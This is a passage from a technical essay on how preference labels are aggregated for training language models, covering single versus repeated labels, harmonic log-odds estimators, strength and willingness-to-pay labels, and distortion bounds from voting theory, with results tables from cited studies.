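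A newer experiment comes closer to preference data. Li and colleagues trained language models to predict the win rate of one response over another, using either 50,000 pairs with one label each or 5,000 pairs with ten. The table compares their predictions with the vote shares from ten labels on each of 1,000 new pairs:

| Training data and method | Squared error, Gemma-2-9B | Squared error, Qwen-2.5-7B |
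|---|---|---|
| 5,000 pairs, supervised training | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| 5,000 pairs, supervised training with written reasoning | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| 50,000 pairs, reinforcement learning with squared-error reward | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| 50,000 pairs, reinforcement learning with logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 0.119 |

Li and colleagues conclude that single labels make better use of a budget, and credit the greater variety of prompts. The best result for each model supports this, but Qwen did worse with the logarithmic reward than with either kind of supervised training. The two budgets also went to different training methods, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the labels from that of reinforcement learning. The labels came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, using randomly chosen personas. A cleaner test would train the same reward model in the same way on human labels, and vary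 only how the developers spread them across comparisons.

Even if single labels are best for training, a test set needs several labels per pair to show whether predicted win rates are accurate. The result also depends on which labels the test uses. For example, Kaufmann and colleagues trained on individual labels but tested against majority labels. In the three-response profile, a model trained perfectly on individual labels would fail such a test on the pair X and Y, because it predicts that X wins only 42% of the time.

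### All labels or majority labels on MultiPref and HelpSteer2

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained two Bradley-Terry reward models for each dataset, one on majority labels and the other on every annotator's label as a separate example. Both started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and each dataset had 500 held-out pairs for testing. Both models used the same number of comparisons, so the experiment tests how to use extra labels, not whether to buy them.

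The first two rows below give the average win probability a model assigns to the response it scores higher. Accuracy is the share of individual annotators' labels that agree with the model.

| | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence when annotators agree on a winner | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Confidence when most call it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
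| Accuracy | 66.3% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| Detection of contested pairs | 0.458 | 0.438 | 0.482 | 0.489 |

As the theory predicts, majority labels make the models more confident. On MultiPref, confidence is 0.79 with majority labels and 0.67 with all labels, which correspond to score gaps of about 1.3 and 0.7. Keeping all labels also roughly halves the gap on ties, from 0.66 to 0.32. It would therefore affect the policy much as doubling λ would. The effect on HelpSteer2 is smaller. Accuracy hardly changes, and with 500 test pairs the differences may well be due to chance.

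The last row is more disappointing if keeping dissenting labels is meant to teach a model where people disagree. It measures how well a small score gap identifies pairs on which annotators had strong, opposing preferences, with 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing. All four models do slightly worse than guessing. If every response could be given its own separate score, a pair that splits annotators evenly would have a gap of zero. But a real model has to infer disagreement on new pairs from the text, and these models evidently hadn't learned to do so from three to five labels per training pair.

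Zhang and colleagues got better results by training the model to predict two numbers for each response, an average reward and a variance, and to match the whole distribution of annotators' answers. Detection rose to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, while accuracy stayed about the same. This model was also trained on ties and on whether a preference was slight or significant. An earlier kind of two-number model, trained only on which response each annotator preferred, reached 0.549 on MultiPref, but with an accuracy of just 53.3%.

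## More comparisons from the same annotator

In the running example at β = 5, A is the better response but wins only 49.3% of labels. Labels from new people only make the estimate of that figure more precise, whereas a second label from the same person shows how consistently that person chooses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who picks A with probability p has a utility gap of log(p / (1 − p)) / β. Wheelchair users pick A 99.3% of the time, so their gap must be much larger than that of everyone else, who pick B only 56.2% of the time.

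The table shows how often a series of answers all agree, assuming that each answer is a fresh draw:

| Answers | From one person | From different people |
|---|---|---|
| A twice | 27.1% | 24.3% |
| B twice | 28.4% | 25.7% |
| A three times | 17.4% | 12.0% |
| B three times | 16.0% | 13.0% |

B wins more single labels, but three As in a row from the same person are more common than three Bs, because A's supporters rarely make mistakes. Two answers per person are not enough to show this. If a person picks A with probability p, the probability of two As minus that of two Bs is p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1, which is also the gap for a single label. A second answer shows that some people choose consistently, but a third is needed to show which option they favor.

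### Why anonymous labels are not enough

Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous labels, even in the weak sense of reliably beating a guess. One of their proofs combines groups whose labels cancel out. With two responses and β = 1, it can produce this population:

| Share of people | Chance of picking a | Utility gap in favour of a |
|---|---|---|
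| 25% | 96.7% | 3.37 |
| 25% | 36.7% | −0.55 |
| 50% | 33.3% | −0.69 |

Response a is better than b by 0.36 on average, yet it wins exactly half of the labels. Swapping the names of the two responses gives a second population in which b is better by 0.36, but each response still wins half of the anonymous labels. Three answers from each person would distinguish the two populations, since in the first a wins all three 25.7% of the time and b 21.2%, and in the second these percentages are reversed.

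A shorter proof in the same paper adds more and more indifferent people to a population and scales up everyone else's utilities to keep the averages fixed. Any sample of a given size then consists almost entirely of coin flips by indifferent people. This argument doesn't use anonymity, so it also applies to linked labels. If a handful of people have enormous stakes, the sample will probably miss them, and asking the others more questions doesn't help. Positive results therefore need a limit on utilities or a guarantee that every kind of person takes part.

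### Linking two labels

The least demanding remedy from Shirali and colleagues needs only pairs of labels that the developers know came from the same person, even if the two labels concern different prompts. The developers train a model to predict how likely one person is to give both answers. If they give the model the same comparison twice, it estimates the average of p², and therefore how much p varies between people.

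That variation goes into a correction to DPO. Let g be β times a person's utility gap and ḡ its average. Then

win rate ≈ σ(ḡ) + ½ × σ''(ḡ) × Var(g),

where σ'' is the second derivative of the sigmoid. Ordinary DPO leaves out the last term. In a simulation with three equally common types of people, DPO favoured a compromise, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average utility.

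The correction does little when two responses are nearly tied, because σ'' is zero at a gap of zero. We should expect such a small effect from a method that uses labels two at a time. In the running example, the correction moves the estimated gap from −0.005 to −0.006, while the true gap is 0.055.

### Panels with one member of each type

Shirali and colleagues also propose a loss that finds the best policy exactly, given enough data. It requires more than linked labels. The population must consist of N equally common types, and each comparison needs a label from every type. The loss uses only the unanimous panels. Multiplying the members' odds gives

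P(all pick a) / P(all pick b) = exp(β × N × average utility gap),

so the split among unanimous panels depends on the average gap alone. Ordinary DPO with its score gaps multiplied by N then recovers the right policy.

This approach requires a very large number of labels. If the running example has ten types, one of them wheelchair users, about one panel in 1,600 is unanimous, and 94% of those choose A. Each usable example therefore takes roughly 16,000 labels.

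Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any consistent loss must ignore every panel that disagrees if it trains the policy directly and depends on the text only through the probabilities that the policy and reference policy assign. Developers can use all the labels if they instead train a separate reward model for each type, average the scores and relabel the data with the average. The number of models to train and store then grows with the number of types.

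In an experiment on Anthropic's HH data, the researchers gave three simulated annotator types different preferences for response length and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. With anonymous labels, the reward model agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, and the DPO policy on 67.4%. With unanimous labels, these figures rose to 93.9% and 71.7%. But the researchers redrew the three labels for each pair until all three agreed, and the comparison doesn't count the labels they discarded.

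### Asking one person the same question d times

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how to rank language models by average utility from repeated comparisons. They draw a random person with a random task, choose a pair of models, and collect d answers from that person on that pair. They ask how large d must be for a finite number of people to be enough to find the correct ranking. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that all answers follow Bradley-Terry with the same known β, and that repeated answers are independent. Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two models.

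The obvious method estimates each person's gap from their W wins out of d as log(W / (d − W)) / β, cuts the estimate off at −1 and 1, and averages over people. The cut-off causes a bias because, if someone's true gap is 1, errors can only lower the estimate, by order 1/√d on average. Suppose slightly more than a third of people have a gap of 1 and the rest have a gap of −1/2. The true average is just above zero, but the underestimate in the first group pushes the estimated average below zero. Adding people only makes the wrong answer more certain, so the method needs d of order 1/Δ².

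Aiyer and Shao fix this with a series for the log-odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = Σ over k ≥ 1 of [p^k − (1 − p)^k] / k.

It follows from −log(1 − p) = p + p²/2 + p³/3 + …, minus the same series for −log p. Each term is something that repeated answers can estimate, since p^k is the probability that a person picks the first option k times in a row. With d answers, one can estimate the first d terms without bias by checking whether the first k answers all agree. Averaging over every order in which the same answers could have arrived gives a simple formula:

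estimated gap = (H_W − H_(d−W)) / β, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H_0 = 0.

Someone who picks A in three answers out of four gets H₃ − H₁ = 0.83 before dividing by β, compared with log 3 = 1.10 from the ordinary formula. Someone who picks A all four times gets 2.08 instead of infinity. The remaining bias is the tail of the series, which shrinks at least as fast as σ(β)^d, so d of order log(1/Δ) is enough. (Recalibrating the cut-off estimates with a lookup table achieves the same order, but the proof needs more people.)

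The running example shows what this means at β = 5. The table gives the expected estimate of A's lead, which is really 0.055:

| Answers per person | Cut-off average | Harmonic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.013 | −0.003 |
| 2 | −0.013 | −0.004 |
| 3 | 0.002 | −0.003 |
| 5 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.047 |

Here the cruder method finds the better response sooner. The harmonic estimate has the better guarantee, but it isn't better on every population.

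Collecting more answers from each annotator can also greatly reduce the number of annotators needed. The harmonic estimate needs about 100,000 annotators to put A ahead with 97.5% probability when each gives five answers, but only about 1,300 when each gives ten.

The logarithm does not show how strongly the required number of answers depends on β. For a gap of 0.055, the proof requires 23 answers per person at β = 1 and about 1,350 at β = 5. Reliable annotators rarely contradict themselves, so it takes many answers to estimate how reliable they are.

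### A random number of answers

A randomized version reduces the average number of answers to a constant. For each person, the developers draw a random number K, collect K answers, and estimate only the first K terms of the series. They divide term k by the probability that K is at least k, to make up for the times they leave it out. Most people answer once or twice, and a few answer many times. With the settings in Aiyer and Shao's experiments, the average stays below 2.4 answers at β = 1 and below 5.8 at β = 5, however small Δ is. The maximum still has to grow like log(1/Δ), unless the developers set no maximum.

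No method can improve on the logarithm in the worst case. The probability of any series of d answers is a polynomial of degree d in p, so the data depend on the population only through the averages of p, p², …, p^d. The log-odds is not a polynomial, so two populations can have the same d averages even though a different model is better in each. For a gap of 0.055 at β = 5, the resulting bound shows that any method needs at least three answers per person.

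### Experiments with simulated answers

Aiyer and Shao tested the methods on five models at β = 1. One set of populations is synthetic. For the other, they sorted the prompts in LMArena's 140,000 conversations into 30 clusters and used the real votes to estimate how each model's relative performance varies between clusters. They then set the average utilities themselves, 0.005 apart, and simulated all the answers. The table gives the smallest number of answers they tried, from a fixed list, at which each method's expected scores rank all five models correctly:

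| Population | Δ | Cut-off average | Harmonic | Randomized: maximum (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, most divided | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 (1) |
| Synthetic, most divided | 0.015 | 512 | 4 | 4 (1.84) |
| Synthetic, most divided | 0.002 | 24,576 | 12 | 12 (2.24) |
| Arena, actual mix of prompts | 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 1 (1) |
| Arena, hardest mix of prompts | 0.005 | 96 | 4 | 4 (1.84) |

For the last row, they reweighted the clusters to make the cut-off average misleading. One answer was enough until the mix was about 90% of the way to this extreme weighting.

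β = 1 is an easy case, so this is weak evidence that repetition is rarely necessary. At β = 1, a majority vote between two options loses less than 0.02 in average utility, compared with up to 0.21 at β = 5. The limit at β = 1 explains the jump in the synthetic results between gaps of 0.02 and 0.015.

The number of people required is also a serious obstacle. On the hardest Arena mix, with 32 answers each from 100,000 simulated people, the harmonic method recovered the full ranking in 60% of runs and the randomized one, which used far fewer answers, in 9%. With a million people, the figures rose to nearly 100% and 64%. Real users seldom give even a few answers. Aiyer and Shao note that an early Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average, and those votes were not repeated answers to the same question.

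### When repeated answers are not independent

All of this assumes that a person who is asked the same question repeatedly answers independently each time. But people remember what they said and may want to look consistent. Gölz and colleagues allow for this in their model, where a person who gets the same pair twice may give perfectly correlated answers, in which case d answers contain no more information than one.

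The harm from memory depends on how many annotators repeat their earlier answers. Suppose that in the running example some annotators repeat their first answer and the others choose afresh each time. With five answers per person, the harmonic estimate puts B ahead again once more than 19% of annotators repeat themselves. With ten answers, the threshold is 61%. Developers can space out the repeats or hide them among other items, which should make annotators less likely to remember their earlier answers.

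Spacing does not help with people whose answers contain no noise. Someone with a mild but settled taste, like the earlier preference for bullet points, gives the same answer every time, and the harmonic estimate counts this consistency as a strong preference. If nobody in the running example made mistakes, ten answers per person, analysed as if β were 5, would put B ahead by 0.47. If only 3% of B's supporters always pick B and everyone else behaves as the model assumes, ten answers per person are still enough to put B ahead.

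A more fundamental problem than memory is that repeated answers identify only the product of β and the utility gap. A careful person with a mild preference and a careless person with a strong one can have the same p. Aiyer and Shao avoid this by assuming that β is known and the same for everyone, which seems the least realistic part of their model.

### Different questions and known groups

Asking each person several different questions avoids the memory problem. If a person cares about a feature equally in every city, questions about ten cities can replace ten repeats of the Lisbon question. This requires knowing which questions measure the same preference. It also doesn't solve the problem of β, because a person who applies a mild taste consistently will do so in every city.

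Developers can do without repeated answers if they know which group each annotator belongs to. Suppose they know who uses a wheelchair. Wheelchair users pick A 99.3% of the time, which gives a gap of 1, and everyone else picks A 43.8% of the time, which gives a gap of −0.05. Weighting these gaps by group size recovers the true average of 0.055, with one label per person. But preferences within each group have to be fairly uniform. If the developers know only that 20% of people have some disability, and half of those use wheelchairs, the same calculation gives −0.003, and B still scores higher than A.

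Collecting more comparisons per person doesn't help if training ignores who gave them. The upper bounds that Gölz and colleagues prove for Borda and Nash learning hold for any number of comparisons per person, however correlated the answers are, because win rates don't depend on who answered what. Extra comparisons do reduce sampling error, but only up to a point that depends on how rare the rarest response is.

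Their lower bound of H/L still covers Borda when people answer several comparisons each. It also covers any other rule that gives a response probability of at most 1/m when that response loses to each of the other m − 1 by majority. Maximal lotteries satisfy this condition too, and social choice theorists usually regard the condition as a minimum requirement. To improve on the bound, a rule must sometimes favour a response that loses every majority vote, as the harmonic estimate does when it picks A.

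## Labels that state how strong a preference is

Developers can ask annotators how strongly they prefer a response instead of inferring it from repeated answers. If annotators truthfully report the difference in utility between the two responses, and do so on a common scale, one annotator per comparison is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. Using a single annotator adds only sampling error, while the distortion comes from the binary label.

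### One report per comparison

Suppose a randomly drawn annotator i reports the number wᵢ = uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b). Averaging over the draw gives

E[wᵢ] = AvgUtil(a) − AvgUtil(b),

because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. Each report is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gap that matters. In the running example, 10% of annotators report +1 and 90% report −0.05, so the mean report is +0.055 and A comes out ahead. With 130 annotators who give one report each, A leads with 98% probability. The harmonic estimate needed about 1,300 annotators with ten answers each.

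A reward model can learn from these reports by minimising squared error,

Σ (r(a) − r(b) − w)²,

and the best score gap for a pair is then its mean report. The average utilities fit every pair at once, so the result doesn't depend on how often the developers sample each pair, as it does with Borda scores. With unlimited truthful reports, the top-scoring response is the best one, and the distortion is 1.

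As with binary labels, developers have to pool reports across prompts when each prompt has only one report. If 10,000 cities share one weight for wheelchair access, the fitted weight is about +0.055, whereas binary labels gave −2.2. The score gap is now in units of utility, so the effect of λ depends on the size of the stakes. Because the average stakes are small, the policy returns A only 63% of the time at λ = 0.1, but it returns A 99.6% of the time at λ = 0.01.

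### One person and two prompts

Binary labels can lead to the wrong choice of model even when only one person's preferences count. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, consider a developer with a single preference over whole models. They prove that no algorithm that uses only labels of which response is better on each prompt can always select the best available model.

The proof needs two models and two prompts:

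1. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and model 2 gives the better answer to a request for a wedding speech. The models are otherwise identical, and no other model is available.
2. In one possible world, the medical improvement is worth 5 and the better speech is worth 1, so model 1 is better overall. In another, the values are 1 and 5, and model 2 is better.
3. The binary labels are the same in both worlds, since the same answer wins on each prompt.
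4. The algorithm must therefore select the same model in both worlds, and it is wrong in one of them.

The argument depends on the restricted choice of models. If the developers could combine the two better answers in one model, they wouldn't need to know which improvement matters more. In practice, the KL penalty and shared weights force trade-offs between prompts. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run, 27% ended with a higher loss than at the start. That is consistent with such trade-offs, although some of those examples may have had labels that most people would reject.

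Their proof also assumes labels without mistakes, so it doesn't rule out learning the strength of a preference from Bradley-Terry noise. They reply that noise is a poor guide to importance. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling error, and nearly everyone would prefer one without dangerous medical advice, so the two win rates are almost identical even though the medical advice matters much more.

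### Willingness to pay as a training signal

Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators for the most they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, labelled more than 25,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and Chatbot Arena. Each training pair had one annotator. The annotators estimated that stating an amount made labelling 6–10% slower, a small delay that is worthwhile if the amounts are informative.

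The amounts seem to track importance, at least in clear cases. One annotator gave a value of 6.34 to replacing the spreadsheet error "#NAME?" with a proper answer about data structures. A slightly better explanation of the term "nuclear family" received a value of 0.13. But on a separate set of pairs, the annotators' "congruence" was only about 67%.

The researchers replaced the DPO loss with the squared error between the scaled log-ratios and the stated amounts. They called this method cardinal DPO (CDPO) and tested it in three ways.

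In the first and most direct test, annotators labelled three prompts on which two models differed, then said which model they preferred overall. The algorithms only had to decide how much weight to give each model. CDPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3% (these sum to more than 100% because either choice counted as correct when the annotator was indifferent). This result is decent evidence that people can state amounts that match their own overall judgements. The test doesn't show whether amounts from different people are comparable. The researchers also chose this design after piloting several and seeing promising results.

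In the second test, a reward model stood in for people and supplied exact utility gaps. Mistral-7B's mean reward was 50% higher when it was fine-tuned with CDPO than with DPO. CDPO was better after 2,000 training steps than DPO was after more than 14,000. These are gains in average utility, but they were measured with only one simulated judge, which had no noise.

The third test used the human amounts to train the same language model:

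| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the response that the annotator preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

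CDPO gets about as many pairs right as DPO, but it does better on the pairs that matter more and worse on style, as the theory predicts. The size of the gain is uncertain because the table has no error bars and the unweighted results are barely better than chance. The results also depend heavily on λ, which is 0.1 in the table. At λ = 0.01, the weighted figures were 47.2% for DPO and 75.6% for CDPO, while at λ = 0.25 both methods favoured the preferred response only 34% of the time.

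### A few strength levels in voting theory

Exact amounts may be too much to ask for, but a coarse statement of strength already helps. Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu (2019), in *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice*, measure strength as a ratio of distances. If a person is twice as far from b as from a, they prefer a with strength 2. Each person says which response they prefer and whether the strength exceeds a threshold τ. With two responses, the best deterministic rule has distortion

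max{ (τ + 2)/τ, (3τ − 1)/(τ + 1) }.

The first term comes from ties between people with strong preferences, and the second from ties between people with weak ones. If τ is low, too many different people count as strong, and if it is high, too many count as weak. The two terms are equal at τ = 1 + √2, or about 2.41, where the distortion is 1.83. A majority vote achieves this distortion if each strong preference counts about 2.41 times as much as a weak one.

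| What each person states about two responses | Lowest possible metric distortion, deterministic rule |
|---|---|
| Which one they prefer | 3 |
| Also whether the strength exceeds 2.41 | 1.83 |
| The exact strength | 1.41 |
| The difference in distance, on a common scale | 1 |

With one extra bit per label, a deterministic rule therefore has a better guarantee than any lottery based on votes alone, whose distortion is at least 2. Abramowitz and colleagues also show that a threshold of 2 gives a distortion of 2 even if the rule uses only the labels of people with strong preferences, so knowing how many people feel strongly can be more useful than knowing what everyone prefers.

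Exact ratios still leave some distortion because they can't be used to compare one person's distances with another's. For example, response P could be at 0 on a line and Q at 1, with half the people at 0.29 and the other half at 1.71. Everyone is 2.41 times closer to their favourite, so the reports are tied. But the first group is only 0.41 farther from Q than from P, while the second is 1 farther from P than from Q. The average distance to P is therefore 1.41 times the average distance to Q.

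The running example shows another limit. In its metric version, wheelchair users strongly prefer A and everyone else very weakly prefers B. With strong preferences weighted at 2.41 votes each, A gets 0.24 votes per person against 0.90 for B, so B wins. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the total distance from people to B is only 1.12 times the total distance to A.

The benefit shrinks with more responses. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) studies rankings in which people mark the large drops between neighbouring choices. Its lower bound on distortion is the same 1.83 for two responses, but 2.41 for ten, even at the best threshold, and it approaches 3 as the number of responses grows. The guarantee is better for some ballots. If "strong" means at least three times closer, and everyone's first strong mark comes between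 their second and third choices, one of the paper's rules has distortion of at most 2.33.

These results hold only if everyone marks every strong preference. If marking is voluntary, the best guarantee goes back to 3, because people might mark nothing. An unmarked preference is informative only if the annotator would have marked a strong one, so an annotation form should make everyone choose a strength instead of offering an optional box for strong preferences.

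Kahng, Latifian and Shah (2023) first studied the same ballot for utilities that add up to 1, in *Voting with Preference Intensities*. With these utilities, marks don't improve the worst-case order for lotteries, which remains √m with m responses even if marking is compulsory. Ignoring marks that people have made can still make the ratio much worse. Suppose there are 10,000 responses and 100 equal groups, each with its own favourite. One group marks every step of its ranking as a drop of at least half, and the others mark nothing. A lottery that ignores the marks may give that group's favourite a probability of only 1%, and its ratio can then be about 50, whereas always choosing that favourite has a ratio of at most 4 on the same ballots. For deterministic rules with compulsory marks, Kahng and colleagues leave open whether a well-chosen threshold could improve on the usual order of m². Their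 lower bound falls to m^(5/4) at one threshold, so a large improvement may be possible.

### How training uses strength

Developers collected strength labels well before this theory reached preference fine-tuning. For Llama 2, a family of open models from 2023, Meta asked annotators how much better the preferred response was. It then trained the reward model with a margin m that was larger for stronger preferences:

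Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − m).

The margin raises the target score gap on important pairs, but it gives a minority with strong preferences little extra influence. When two scores are equal, a label pushes them apart with a force of σ(m), which is 1/2 with no margin and never exceeds 1. The strongest label therefore counts at most twice as much as the weakest, and a minority of at most a third can never win this way. In the running example, if annotators make no mistakes, A has 10% of the labels and B stays ahead at any margin. The margin can help the minority when the labels are nearly tied. At β = 5, with a margin of 1 for wheelchair users and 0 for everyone else, the total force is 0.270 for A and 0.253 for B.

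Multiplying each label's term by its strength is more effective. With exact strengths, A's labels have a total weight of 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 and B's have 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so A wins. NVIDIA has used this kind of scaling on HelpSteer data, where annotators choose among three strengths. If those are coded as 1, 2 and 3, they differ by at most a factor of three, but the strengths in the running example differ by a factor of twenty. Even if every wheelchair user chose 3 and everyone else chose 1, B would win by 0.9 to 0.3.

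Filtering can remove information about preference strength before training begins. Wang and colleagues keep the three HelpSteer3 annotations that agree most. If five annotators label each pair in the running example, at least three come from the majority 99.1% of the time. In those cases, the filter keeps three matching labels from the majority and removes any strong label for A.

MixDPO takes a different approach and infers strength from binary labels. Imai and colleagues replace the single sensitivity parameter in DPO with a random one, and learn its distribution during training. The loss for a pair becomes

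−log E[ σ(s × (difference in log-ratios)) ],

where s is the random sensitivity. All labels share one distribution, so the method can't tell that a particular label came from someone who cared a great deal. It changes the shape of the choice curve. With two responses, the one with more than half the labels still gets the higher score, which means that B still wins the running example at β = 5.

Imai and colleagues report an aggregate gain of 11.2 points over DPO for Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. They measured how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred the tuned model's responses to those of an earlier version, and how much more probable the model made the responses that annotators preferred. On PRISM, the second measure also improved when they gave demographic groups equal weight. Meta and NVIDIA judged their strength-based losses mainly by reward-model accuracy, which counts a trivial error as much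 as a serious one. The weighted accuracy that Whitfill and Slocum report comes closer to measuring average utility, but it relies on five people's stated amounts. None of these experiments measures average utility across a diverse population.

### When people use the scale differently

The calculation of +0.055 assumed that a report of 1 means the same thing from everyone. The table shows what happens to the running example when this fails:

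| How people report | Wheelchair users | Everyone else | Mean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| True utility gaps | +1 | −0.05 | +0.055 |
| Everyone else uses numbers three times as large | +1 | −0.15 | −0.035 |
| A random half of each group uses numbers three times as large | +2 on average | −0.10 on average | +0.11 |
| All reports have size 1 | +1 | −1 | −0.80 |

In the second row, a threefold difference in scale use makes B the winner. Any factor above 2.22 would do so. In the third row, the same difference is harmless because it has nothing to do with which response people prefer. If sᵢ is the factor by which person i stretches the scale and gᵢ is their true gap, then

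mean report = E[s] × E[g] + Cov(s, g).

The first term always has the right sign, so only the covariance can change the winner. Groups that use bigger numbers and also want something different should worry developers more than people who use big numbers in general.

Binary labels have this problem too. If annotators make no mistakes, a binary label is a report whose size is always 1, as in the last row. It treats all preferences as equally strong, which distorts the running example far more than a threefold difference in scale use does.

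Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive constant leaves the best model unchanged, but their adjustment can use a different constant for each person. If wheelchair users care a lot about most prompts and everyone else cares only slightly about any, the adjustment produces the last row of the table. If everyone cares equally strongly about some prompts, and other people just don't care much about this one, it works as intended. Choosing this adjustment is therefore a decision about how to compare people, much like the rescaling of utilities discussed at the start.

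Measuring preferences in money introduces another bias, because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person. Suppose wheelchair users had less money and stated a third of the amount that others would for the same gain in utility. The mean would then be 0.033 − 0.045 = −0.012, and B would win. Whitfill and Slocum assume that a dollar is worth the same whatever else a person has. They also tried asking people to value each improvement relative to a fixed reference improvement. This removes the effect of wealth, but the answers are comparable across people only if everyone values the reference about equally.

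### Exaggeration and inconsistency

A mean is easy to manipulate. On a scale from −1 to 1, anyone who wants B to win does best to report −1, however weak their preference. If 6.5% of B's supporters did this in the running example, B would take the lead. If every annotator exaggerated fully, the reports would be equivalent to error-free votes, which favour B even more than ordinary binary labels do at β = 5.

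Abramowitz and colleagues assume truthful reports, and argue that this is often more reasonable for strengths than for votes, because people frequently reveal strength by spending time or money, or without trying to. This fits political campaigns better than paid annotation, where typing a larger number takes no extra time or money. But contractors who will never use the model have little reason to exaggerate. Whitfill and Slocum didn't charge people the amounts they stated, and cite evidence that stated and paid amounts usually don't differ much. If everyone overstates by the same factor, the ranking doesn't change.

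Deducting points for strong reports could discourage exaggeration. Suppose an annotator loses w²/2 points for a report of size w, and the report changes the outcome by k × w, where k measures its influence. An annotator with utility gap g then maximizes k × g × w − w²/2 by reporting w = k × g, so reports are again proportional to true gaps. This works only if points are equally valuable to everyone, which brings back the problem of a common scale.

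Payment can also cause problems. Whitfill and Slocum paid annotators bonuses for agreeing with each other. In the running example, a wheelchair user who wanted the bonus should pick B, because nine out of ten people do.

When annotators report inconsistently but their errors average out to zero, the mean stays unbiased and only the number of labels needed increases. If each report in the running example had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, it would take about 240 annotators instead of 130 for A to come out ahead with nearly the same certainty. Errors at the end of the scale don't average out, because someone whose true gap is 1 can only understate it. But A would still lead as long as the wheelchair users' reports averaged more than 0.45.

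A strength scale also lets people report that they have no preference. A forced binary choice turns their indifference into a vote, whereas a report of zero lets the people who do have a preference determine the sign of the mean gap. It is uncertain whether annotators would use zero this way, because some PRISM participants rated identical replies inconsistently.

Response times offer a check that doesn't depend on the scale. Halpern and colleagues point to research suggesting that how long someone takes to choose is related to how strong their preference is. Developers can record response times without asking another question, though a quick answer could also come from an annotator who didn't read the responses.
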